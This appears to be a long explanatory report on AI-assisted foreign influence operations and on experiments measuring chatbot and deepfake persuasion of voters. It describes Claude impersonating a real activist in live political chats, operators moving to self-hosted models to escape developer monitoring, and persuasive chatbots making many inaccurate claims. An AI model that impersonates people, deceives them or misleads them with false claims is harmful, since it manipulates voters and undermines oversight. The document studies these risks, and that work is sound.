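An operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, delegated more of its work to AI than most. Its members had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know the account was AI-assisted. This is a step toward the swarms of AI-run accounts that Schroeder and colleagues worry about, although a committee of people still approved much of the group's work.

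### Iran's invented reporters

On October 8, 2026, less than four weeks before the midterms, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had closed the accounts of an Iranian operation it called "Bogus Bylines". Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the operators had invented at least seven journalists and used AI to pitch articles about the war between the United States and Iran to real editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in roughly a dozen small or medium-sized outlets around the world that mostly covered international affairs.

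i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) reports that the operation also wrote social media comments portraying Iran as a victim standing up to an aggressive United States, and Israel as an unreliable ally.

OpenAI gave the operation a 4 because real outlets had published its work. The articles often drew few comments or reactions. That is a poor measure of readership, since most readers never comment, but a dozen specialist sites are unlikely to have brought the operation a mass audience. OpenAI thought it looked like a commercial firm working for a client, but did not identify the client. The articles were about the war, and the published accounts don't connect them to any candidate or election.

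Two operations that OpenAI reported in February had used the same method, and OpenAI gave both a low Category 4 for the same reason. Johnson nevertheless describes the October cases as the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI had reported. One of the February operations placed articles on Argentine news sites in defense of an alleged Russian cult leader. The other, probably run from Russia, published in African outlets under the name of Dr. Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he exists.

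### Two Russian think tanks

The International Burke Institute calls itself an "expert community" and gives an address in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and published a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably and Western countries harshly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked from the site's listed experts were copied from elsewhere. An article on migration policy appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. Fortune (2026) found that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed, and that one listed author did not know the site was using her name. The institute rejects the charge that it is not a legitimate think tank.

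AI played a minor part in this. Users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting the institute's articles on X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram, along with replies to real Substack writers. They also had it design logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States and other countries. OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the site. The operators could copy real scholarship, which was probably more convincing than anything a model could have written for them.

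Typical posts got few views, and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers, but most of the Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3 and did not identify any election as its target.

The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October reached further. "Dark Clark" ran a supposed Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center, with a fictional leader, Mia Clark. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but it also got involved in local politics. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to shut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. OpenAI rated the operation 5, citing official denials and fact-checks in several countries.

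A denial shows that officials thought the story was worth answering, but it doesn't show how many Bolivians believed it. It's also unclear how much of the success was due to AI. The center's local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, seem to have produced most of its original content. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors.

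### Chinese accounts and American data centers

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that had joined American arguments about technology. One group was probably run by the social media team of a private company working for provincial governments. Posing as Americans, the team posted on X that data centers were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. It had ChatGPT draw comic strips about a grid operator's auctions, and posted some of its material next to links to real news stories. The other group attacked US tariffs and told ChatGPT to put President Trump in its cartoons but leave out Xi Jinping.

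Hardly anyone responded to the fake accounts. OpenAI rated the activity Category 1 and named no election as a target. OpenAI depends on data centers, so it has an interest in associating critics of data centers with China. But its evidence doesn't support dismissing those critics. OpenAI called the debate over data centers legitimate, and the fake accounts were repeating a complaint that Americans were already making.

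The reports by the user linked to Chinese law enforcement give a rare view of a whole unit's results. By this user's count, the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments, a level many ordinary users could reach with a good post.

### The audience comes with the account

A Russian case in OpenAI's February report comes close to a natural experiment on why some propaganda spreads. Someone linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827.

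The same model wrote all the tweets from the same request, so the quality of the AI can't explain much of the gap. The sample is only six tweets, and one may have had better wording or timing. But the larger cases fit the same pattern. NPR reports that OpenAI compared the campaigns it exposed in October and found that stories planted in established media seemed to reach more people than networks of fake accounts. Among Anthropic's nine cases, the operations with the largest real audiences could use state media, including radio and global television. The radio station in the Central African Republic reached Category 4 with daily broadcasts.

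In each case the operators relied on an audience that someone had already built. AI can write the article and help with the letter to the editor, but it can't quickly give a new account 600,000 real followers.

### Before and after AI

Threat reports can't show how much difference AI made, because they rarely include a period when the same operation worked without it. *Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, compares DC Weekly, a Russian operation's website that posed as an American news outlet, before and after it started using AI. In September 2023 the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' stories. Its operators sometimes published bits of their prompts by mistake, which helped the researchers date the change.

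After the switch, the site more than doubled its daily output and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed articles from before and after the switch to nearly 900 American adults, who found the later ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

The growth may have had other causes, because the site was not randomly assigned to use AI. Its operators may have got more money or decided to expand at the same time. The survey participants read the articles because researchers showed them the text. The results are good evidence that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but they don't show whether more Americans came across it.

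The network behind DC Weekly later stopped depending on companies that could close its accounts. In September 2025 the security firm Recorded Future reported that the network, which it calls CopyCop and links to Russian military intelligence, was running its own modified versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have seen what the network wrote on its own machines. It had set up at least 200 new websites since March 2025, aimed mainly at the United States, France and Canada. In 2024 it had published material about the US presidential election.

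### Which operations aimed at elections?

Most of the operations above promoted a government's general view of the world, but a smaller number targeted a particular vote. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes Iranian accounts that produced articles for five websites and comments for more than a dozen fake people on X, including material about the US and UK elections. The operation was still active the next year, writing about Iran's negotiations with the United States. OpenAI (2025) found that the operation's typical tweet had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

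Four later cases also involve elections:

| Target | Operator | Use of AI | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova, September 2025 | A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet | Articles for Russian media, including fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu | About 2,000 views for one Telegram post |
| Malaysia, no single vote named | An Istanbul technology company selling to clients | Voter targeting in all 222 constituencies, about 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site | Category 2 |
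| Kenya, 2027 | An unidentified local operator | Batches of tweets saying that the opposition was falling apart | Category 1 |
| Africa, no single vote named | A user linked to Rybar | Editing a proposal for an election interference team | No sign that the team was ever deployed |

The Malaysian platform was the most ambitious. Its builders fed it census data and millions of voter records so that clients could exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Such views make a politician look popular without any voter having seen anything, and they make the operator's own figures useless as a measure of reach.

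Sandu's party won a majority of seats in Moldova's election, but as with Talarico, the win doesn't show that the false claims had no effect. Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted from December 2025 onward, so it closed the accounts at least two months after Moldovans had voted. A ban may therefore come too late to protect the election that an operation targets.

The Rybar proposals priced their most expensive campaign at up to $600,000 a year. They included recruiting local agents and organizing large events as well as running social media accounts, so the people selling election interference evidently don't think generated text is enough.

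### What the threat reports miss

Small audiences in these reports could mean that covert operations usually fail. They could also mean that the companies mostly catch the failures.

There is direct evidence that they miss campaigns. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports from this user mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that the teams ran themselves. OpenAI learned of all this because an official used ChatGPT to edit the reports, and it would have had no record of the work if the official had been more careful.

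Many operations also combine several companies' tools, so each company sees only part of the operation. A Russian operation described in OpenAI (2025) used OpenAI's models to write its text and make some images, but made its videos with other companies' tools. Developers also have trouble identifying propagandists among the users of their own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that a meaningful share of suspicious activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text or building a website.

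Bans also distort the record of how well these operations work. Anthropic says it often stops operations before they have an audience. Such operations look like failures in the report, but nobody can know how they would have done if left alone.

Other biases work in the opposite direction, making operations look more impressive than they are. Anthropic says that it publishes its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so the average operation it catches is probably even less impressive than those in its report. Operators also exaggerate. The claim that one of the October operations got a response from a member of the European Parliament comes from reports that the operation's own staff wrote for their bosses, and they had a reason to overstate their success to keep their jobs.

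A covert operation is unlikely to have reached tens of millions of voters in a major democracy without anyone noticing. An audience that large leaves traces on the platforms, and journalists and researchers look for them. Quieter successes are harder to rule out, because an invented reporter who writes well and never arouses suspicion would be missing from any count of covert operations.

DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether these campaigns influence public opinion is still an open question. That seems right. There is strong evidence that AI makes these operations cheaper. Nothing published so far shows that it has brought them much larger audiences, though the operations most likely to be exceptions are those that haven't been detected.

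### Fewer federal investigators

Intelligence agencies can fill some of these gaps because they can intercept messages between foreign officials. In October 2024 a video appeared to show a man in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up mail ballots cast for Trump. Within about a day, the FBI and two other federal agencies announced that Russians had made it. An AI developer could not have identified its makers, since the video was apparently staged without AI.

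The Trump administration dismantled much of this system in 2025. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared warnings with technology companies. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, suspended funding for a center that election officials used to share information about threats, and put on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. In April, the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. In August, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was winding down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

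Officials justified this by saying that some of these offices had helped to censor Americans and that others duplicated work done elsewhere. The intelligence agencies can still collect information on foreign propaganda, but fewer people were assigned to compile it and pass it on before the midterms.

Companies and private investigators continued to share leads. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation through a tip from OpenAI, and the one in the Central African Republic through a tip from a group that investigates Russian mercenaries. OpenAI began looking into the supposed Dr. Godsin after a lead from Meta. But the companies can't intercept a foreign ministry's messages, and they choose which findings to publish. Fewer federal warnings in 2026 than in 2024 would be weak evidence that foreign governments were doing less.

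## How far can AI change what a voter thinks?

Researchers run experiments to find out how propaganda affects the people who read it, because threat reports can't show this. In these experiments, they decide who hears an AI's arguments and who doesn't.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers recruit participants, usually through a website that pays people to answer surveys, and ask how strongly they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each person at random to one of two groups. The treatment group reads the AI's message or talks to the AI, while the control group does something unrelated, such as watching a video. Afterwards everyone answers the question again.

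Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including age, party and stubbornness. Suppose the treatment group's average rises from 50 to 56 and the control group's from 50 to 51. The control group's 1-point rise can't have come from the AI, so subtracting it from the treatment group's 6-point rise gives an AI effect of 5 percentage points (pp). That average could mean that everyone moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

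In the better experiments, researchers survey the same people again some weeks later, because a short-lived change of mind is of little use to a campaign. Some participants never answer the second survey, and if they differ from those who do, the later result is less reliable.

### Chatbots that argued for candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) came closest to a real campaign. Chatbots argued for real candidates ahead of three national elections. In the United States, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, picked the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them, and wrote a little about why. A chatbot that could search the web received these answers, then argued for either Harris or Trump in three rounds of messages with each person, which took about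 eight minutes.

The conversations moved people 2 to 3 points toward the chatbot's candidate on the 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary *Nature* published with the study. People who initially opposed that candidate moved the most. David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than that of a typical campaign ad.

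People can change their rating of a candidate without changing their vote. A referee noted in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) that some participants may simply have lowered their rating from 100 to 98. Lin and colleagues also asked participants whom they would vote for if the election were that day, which is a more useful measure. The table compares participants who talked to a chatbot supporting a candidate with those who talked to one supporting the opponent.

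| Election | Participants | Candidate | Extra support in stated votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | Kamala Harris | 3.1pp |
| | | Donald Trump | 2.2pp |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Mark Carney | 8.4pp |
| | | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8pp |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5pp |
| | | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3pp |

These figures overstate what one chatbot can do. Everyone in the three election experiments talked to a chatbot that argued for a candidate, so each gap combines one chatbot's effect in favor of a candidate with the other's effect against that candidate. Comparing people's answers before and after the conversation gives smaller numbers. Stated votes rose by 2.1pp for Harris and 1.4pp for Trump, and by 5.0pp for Carney and 7.2pp for Poilievre. There was no control group, so some of these increases might have happened without the chatbots.

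The American effects were probably smaller because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before. A fourth experiment fits this explanation. About 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, a subject on which few voters have lifelong loyalties, and Vargiu and Nai report double-digit shifts on the 100-point scale. If this pattern holds generally, AI can change voters' opinions more in referendums and obscure local races than in a presidential election.

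The American chatbots also made their own candidate's supporters about 2 points more likely to say they would vote. Most of this increase came from people who hadn't been certain to vote. Lin and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in Canada.

The evidence on how long the American effect lasted is mixed. More than a month later, about 84% of the participants answered another survey. Lin and colleagues estimated that 34% of the initial change in candidate preference remained, or 25% if everyone who didn't respond had fully returned to their old opinion. Both figures come from relating each person's later opinion to their earlier change. When the researchers instead compared the two randomly assigned groups directly, the remaining difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from zero. Stated votes for Harris were still 3.0 percentage points higher among people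 who had talked to the Harris chatbot, but the Trump chatbot had no detectable lasting effect on stated votes for Trump.

Lin and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the direct comparison had too few people to detect an effect that had partly faded, but the size of the lasting effect remains uncertain. They also told participants in a debriefing that the AI had been instructed to persuade them and that its messages were not impartial advice. No real operator would add that warning, and it may have weakened the effect.

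### What makes a conversation persuasive

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The issues ranged from healthcare to national security, with a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions. Unlike the election experiments, these had a control group that heard no persuasion. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Across all versions tested, the chatbots moved opinion by an average of 9.4 percentage points.

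To test whether talking to an AI persuades people more than reading what it writes, the researchers gave some participants a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversation shifted people's views by 2.9 percentage points more than the message did for GPT-4o (41% more) and by 3.6 points more for GPT-4.5 (52% more). The messages alone therefore shifted views by about 7 points.

In an earlier paper, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reported that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the recent studies that did not find an advantage for conversation were smaller, and a small study can easily miss a difference of 3 points. But a nine-minute conversation also contains far more argument than a 200-word message, so some of the advantage may come from the extra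 material rather than the back-and-forth.

Most of the covert operations that AI companies have exposed publish posts and articles, so they would gain nothing from the greater persuasiveness of live conversation. One of the few exceptions is the operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, in which Claude held live conversations while posing as an activist.

A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained, so an initial shift of about 10 points would shrink to about 4.

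### Does it help to know the voter?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring an AI's messages to each person, which many people worry about, added an average of 0.43 percentage points to their persuasive effect. They tried three methods, and none added more than 1 percentage point. They gave the model a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations that came with personal details such as age, gender and party, and built a second model that used those details to choose the most promising reply.

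This agrees with an earlier test of written messages, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), which found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 messages tailored to the reader and untailored ones. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found no significant drop in the chatbot's effect on stated votes when it argued without personalization.

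These results suggest that a file of personal data adds little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. Responding to the individual may still help, because people reveal a good deal about themselves once they start arguing with a chatbot. The results are mildly reassuring about projects like the Malaysian platform that loaded millions of voter records, but an operator could also use such records to choose whom to contact, which none of these experiments tested.

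### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues gave each chatbot one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The simplest was to be as persuasive as it could. Others called for techniques from research on human persuasion, such as telling stories or presenting a policy in terms of the listener's moral values. The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6pp, compared with 8.3pp for the simplest instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the simplest instruction, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgment and shares personal experiences.

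The researchers then counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3pp more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Few human canvassers could produce 25 relevant facts in nine minutes.

Many of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate. An AI model with web search rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on facts. They estimated that a chatbot combining every technique that worked, including training to persuade, would shift people's views by 15.9 percentage points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start,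 and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were more likely a byproduct of making so many claims than a cause of persuasion. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive either, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Either way, participants seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence without being able to tell which claims were true.

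Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts by instructing chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, the chatbot for Poilievre raised his stated vote by 7.2 percentage points under its normal instructions but by only 2.5 points under this restriction. The restriction made no significant difference to stated votes for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made less accurate statements. The accuracy gap was 22.5 points on a 100-point scale in the United States, and roughly 5 in Canada and 6 in Poland. Twelve other models had a gap in the same direction when the researchers asked them to write opening arguments for Harris and Trump. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know".

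An AI model also produced these accuracy ratings. When Lin and colleagues tested it on 207 news articles, it agreed with professional fact-checkers more than they agreed with one another. A balanced crowd of Democrats and Republicans also endorsed, on average, its verdicts on all 80 chatbot statements they reviewed. Yet the model seems to have lowered some of the scores for one-sidedness as well as error. It gave 0 out of 100 to a paragraph praising Harris's transparency, largely because the paragraph was subjective and biased. One of the *Nature* referees asked how anyone could fact-check such praise. The ratings therefore seem reliable for the direction of the gap but not for its exact size.

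### Chatbots against campaign ads

Rand compares chatbots with campaign ads using older studies of the ads, which put their effect on vote choice at less than 1 percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai. Those studies used different people and methods from the chatbot experiments. A fair comparison would test a chatbot and an ad in the same experiment.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) did this and found no advantage for AI. In the first experiment, some Americans watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, and after five weeks a little over half of each effect on attitudes to immigration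 policy remained. The chatbot was no more or less persuasive when it presented itself as a human rather than an AI.

The second experiment replaced the long video with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds and used a newer Claude model. It covered immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage. The chatbot again failed to beat the ads, which did slightly better on one of the two measures.

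A year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported a different result, after testing seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. In the first of two experiments, four of the models each raised support for the tuition policy by more than an ad did. Their average effect was 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the ad. These figures measure the increase in the share of people who backed the policy, while the British results measure how far the average opinion moved, so the two can't be compared directly.

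The direct comparison with an ad covers only those four models and one issue. The researchers had planned a second comparison on the minimum wage, but because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the ad. The researchers instead used the ad's effect from their 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. This gave 5.9pp for the ad, compared with 13.6pp for the chatbots.

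The second experiment had no ad. It tested Grok 4 again along with three newer models, and each chatbot argued against the participant's existing opinion:

| Model | Effect on support |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7pp |
| GPT-5 | 15.6pp |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7pp |
| Grok 4 | 11.8pp |

Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement since 2025 to the models' growing general ability. That may well be right, but they also changed other things. The typical chatbot in the 2026 study wrote more than twice as many words per conversation as in the 2025 study. The 2025 chatbots were also told to follow guidelines from research on canvassing, such as building rapport through vulnerability, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that deep canvassing did worse than simply telling a model to persuade. Part of the apparent improvement could come from dropping those guidelines.

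In the 2026 study, half of the chatbots received the same fact-heavy instruction that had worked best in Britain, but overall it did not make them more persuasive. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4pp to 11.0pp. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Persuasion was most strongly associated with calls to action, such as urging the participant to sign a petition. However, the persuasion may have come first, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind.

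The British experiments tested older models on hundreds of issues, while the American ones tested newer models on two. Either difference might explain why the results disagree. Telling a chatbot to use more facts evidently does not reliably make every model more persuasive.

### Do deepfakes convince people?

Experiments on deepfakes seem to contradict each other. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, concluded that fake videos are not uniquely deceptive. In the fall of 2020 they showed Americans an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential candidates. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio recording or text. The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University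 in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video lowered people's opinion of Warren, but not significantly more than an ordinary attack ad did.

In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) showed each of 632 Americans either a real video or a deepfake arguing for or against a fictional housing measure. The deepfakes changed opinions about as much as the real videos, and viewers found the speakers equally credible. Even after the researchers told viewers that the video might be fake, only 16.4% of those who had seen a deepfake identified it as one.

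Both results can be true, because the experiments compared different things. Barari and colleagues compared a fake video with the same lie in other forms, and found that the video was no more effective. Amacher and colleagues compared a fake video with a real one, and found that the fake was no less effective. According to TechBuzz News (2026), two researchers read the same script for these videos, and AI then replaced one researcher's face and voice with the other's. Viewers therefore heard an unknown person make an ordinary argument about housing. Nothing in the content could have shown them that the video was fake, whereas anyone who knew of Warren could ask whether she would really have behaved as the story claimed.

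In a second task in the 2020 study, people looked through a feed of eight news videos and tried to pick out the deepfakes. Their success depended heavily on the content. Only 21% recognized a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, close to the rate for the housing videos, but 89% recognized one in which Trump announced his resignation before the election. People presumably recognized the resignation video as fake because they knew he hadn't resigned, and better video technology won't change that. Voters therefore have more reason to doubt a more damaging fake.

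The housing study is also weaker evidence of persuasion than its conclusion implies. Amacher and colleagues measured how far each person's answer moved in either direction, so people who moved away from the video's position counted as much as people who moved toward it. They had no comparison group that watched no video, and some people would have changed their answers anyway. The study is better evidence that viewers can't spot a good deepfake of a stranger. People who had watched a real video were somewhat more likely to call it a deepfake than people who had watched a deepfake were.

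### Paid participants and real voters

All of these experiments tested people who had agreed to take part and gave the AI their attention. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' research and in both Chen studies came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One of the *Nature* referees noted that someone willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than the average voter.

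Chen and colleagues (2025) stress that a voter has to receive a message before accepting it, and in an experiment the researchers make sure that participants receive it. In a campaign, a voter can skip the ad or close the chat window, and many would never start a nine-minute conversation about tax policy. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results. The most persuasive chatbots also require the most patience, and it is unclear how many people would keep talking to them without being paid.

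Participants in these experiments also heard mostly one side. In a real election, a voter who hears 25 facts in favor of a candidate will probably hear the other campaign's reply before voting, and the number of votes gained from a shift of a few points depends heavily on that reply.

It is unclear what participants believed about the chatbots. According to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), people in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. But Lin and colleagues report in their supplement that they told the American participants the AI was neutral. People may be more guarded with a chatbot they know works for a campaign. The 2025 experiment in which the chatbot sometimes claimed to be human suggests that such labels matter little, but it varied only whether the chatbot was presented as a machine, not whom it was said to work for.

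The outcomes are all self-reported. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered to match. Participants could also say they would vote for Carney without having to do it, and because ballots are secret, researchers can at best check whether someone voted, not for whom.

Most of these problems make AI look more persuasive than it would be in a campaign, but two make it look less persuasive. The experiments tested a single conversation or video, while some voters talk to the same chatbot every day and may trust it more than an unfamiliar one. The newest models tested also date from November 2025. If general ability makes models more persuasive, as Chen and colleagues believe, the chatbots available a year later could outperform them.

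## Can such effects change who wins an election?

An AI that changes minds in an experiment can change who wins an election only if it changes enough votes. The number depends on how many people vote, how many of them the AI reaches, how many of those switch candidates, and how much of the effect survives until they vote:

switched votes = voters × share reached × share switching × share of the effect that lasts

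The share switching is a net figure: the people the AI wins over, minus the people it puts off.

### A worked example

Suppose 5 million people vote and the winner's margin is 1 percentage point, or 50,000 votes. Each voter who switches from the winner to the loser closes the gap by two votes, so 25,000 switches would produce a tie and one more would change the result.

Suppose also that 3% of the people who talk to a chatbot switch sides, and that 40% of the effect lasts until election day. Lin and colleagues found that the largest effect on stated votes in the United States was about 3%. Hackenburg and colleagues and Chen and colleagues (2025) both found that close to 40% of the effect remained after about a month. Of every 1,000 people who talk to the chatbot, 30 switch and 12 are still on the new side when they vote. Getting 25,000 lasting switches therefore takes conversations with about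 2.1 million people, or 42% of everyone who votes.

If the margin is only 0.1 points, or 5,000 votes, 2,500 switches are enough. That takes about 208,000 conversations, with 4.2% of voters. The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Share switching | Share of effect lasting | Voters who must talk to the chatbot, 1-point margin | Same, 0.1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | More than all of them | 12.5% |
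| 3% | 40% | 42% | 4.2% |
| 3% | 100% | 17% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 40% | 12.5% | 1.25% |

The 10% row roughly matches the largest gap Lin and colleagues found in Canada between the stated votes of people who had talked to chatbots arguing for opposing sides.

The formula treats the people reached as average voters, but often they aren't. The Russian posts of 2016, for example, reached strong Republicans more than any other group. An operator who could identify wavering voters would need fewer conversations than the table shows.

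### Points on a scale are not votes

A 3-point shift on an experiment's 100-point scale gives a voter a reason to vote differently only if it moves them across the middle. A voter who goes from 20 to 23 still prefers the same candidate, so a 3-point shift doesn't mean that 3% of voters switch.

Suppose everyone moves by 3 points. If voters are spread evenly along the scale, 3% of them start just below the midpoint and cross it. But in a polarized country, most voters are near the ends. If only 10% are spread evenly between 40 and 60, the same shift switches 1.5% of voters.

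404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Most of them presumably remained likely Trump voters. Even when someone's stated vote changes from undecided to Harris, the margin shifts by one vote, half as much as when someone switches from Trump to Harris.

### The case against large effects

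Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in *Don't Panic Yet* that mass persuasion is hard whatever the tool. The 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion, yet good studies keep finding that political advertising has little effect. In one experiment they cite, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 ads over eight months, with minimal effect. In another, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. This made no detectable difference to turnout or to people's views of the candidates.

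Simon and Altay regard voters' limited attention as the main constraint on AI's influence. AI can write as much as anyone wants, but voters have no more time to read it, and they already get more political messages than they can take in. Most people follow politics through a few sources they trust, and better writing or video doesn't make them trust an unknown one. False content mostly reaches a small fringe who seek it out because it suits their views. These people add to the share of voters reached, but hardly any of them change their vote.

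This argument is strong for fake news sites and social media posts but weaker for chatbots. Simon and Altay accept that people change their minds when they hear good arguments, and that language models can supply them. They reply that the evidence comes from people who were paid to listen. They also relied on earlier findings that chatbots were no more persuasive than the best existing messages, but in August 2025 Chen and colleagues tested newer chatbots, which did better than a campaign ad.

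### What happens when real campaigns contact voters

Field experiments avoid the problem of paying people to listen. A real campaign contacts a random selection of voters before a real election, and researchers then compare how those voters and the voters who weren't contacted vote, or say they will vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined the results of 40 such experiments and added nine new ones.

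When campaigns contacted voters in the last two months before a general election, the average effect on candidate choice was about zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that contact persuades one voter in 800, and they thought the evidence could support at most one in 175. At one in 800, the 25,000 switches in the example would take 20 million contacts, four times the number of voters. At one in 175, the campaign would have to contact 87.5% of the voters.

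These results can't be explained by opposing campaigns cancelling each other out, as weak campaign effects often are. The opposing campaign doesn't know which voters the researchers picked, so its replies reach contacted and uncontacted voters alike. If contact worked, the two groups would still differ. Kalla and Broockman think that by the autumn voters have already heard everything they care to know, and that most of them choose by party label.

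Contacting voters earlier in the year often works, but the effect fades. In one experiment, television ads initially raised a candidate's support by 5.4 percentage points, but a later survey found no effect.

The new experiments tested door-to-door canvassing, which is probably the closest human equivalent of a persuasive chatbot. Canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most to them, then made a case for the candidate on that issue. Lin and colleagues' chatbots did much the same in the United States. According to 404 Media, those conversations took place in late August and early September 2024, two months or more before the election. The field evidence suggests that persuasion this early has an effect that soon fades, so the American result doesn't show that a chatbot would work in October.

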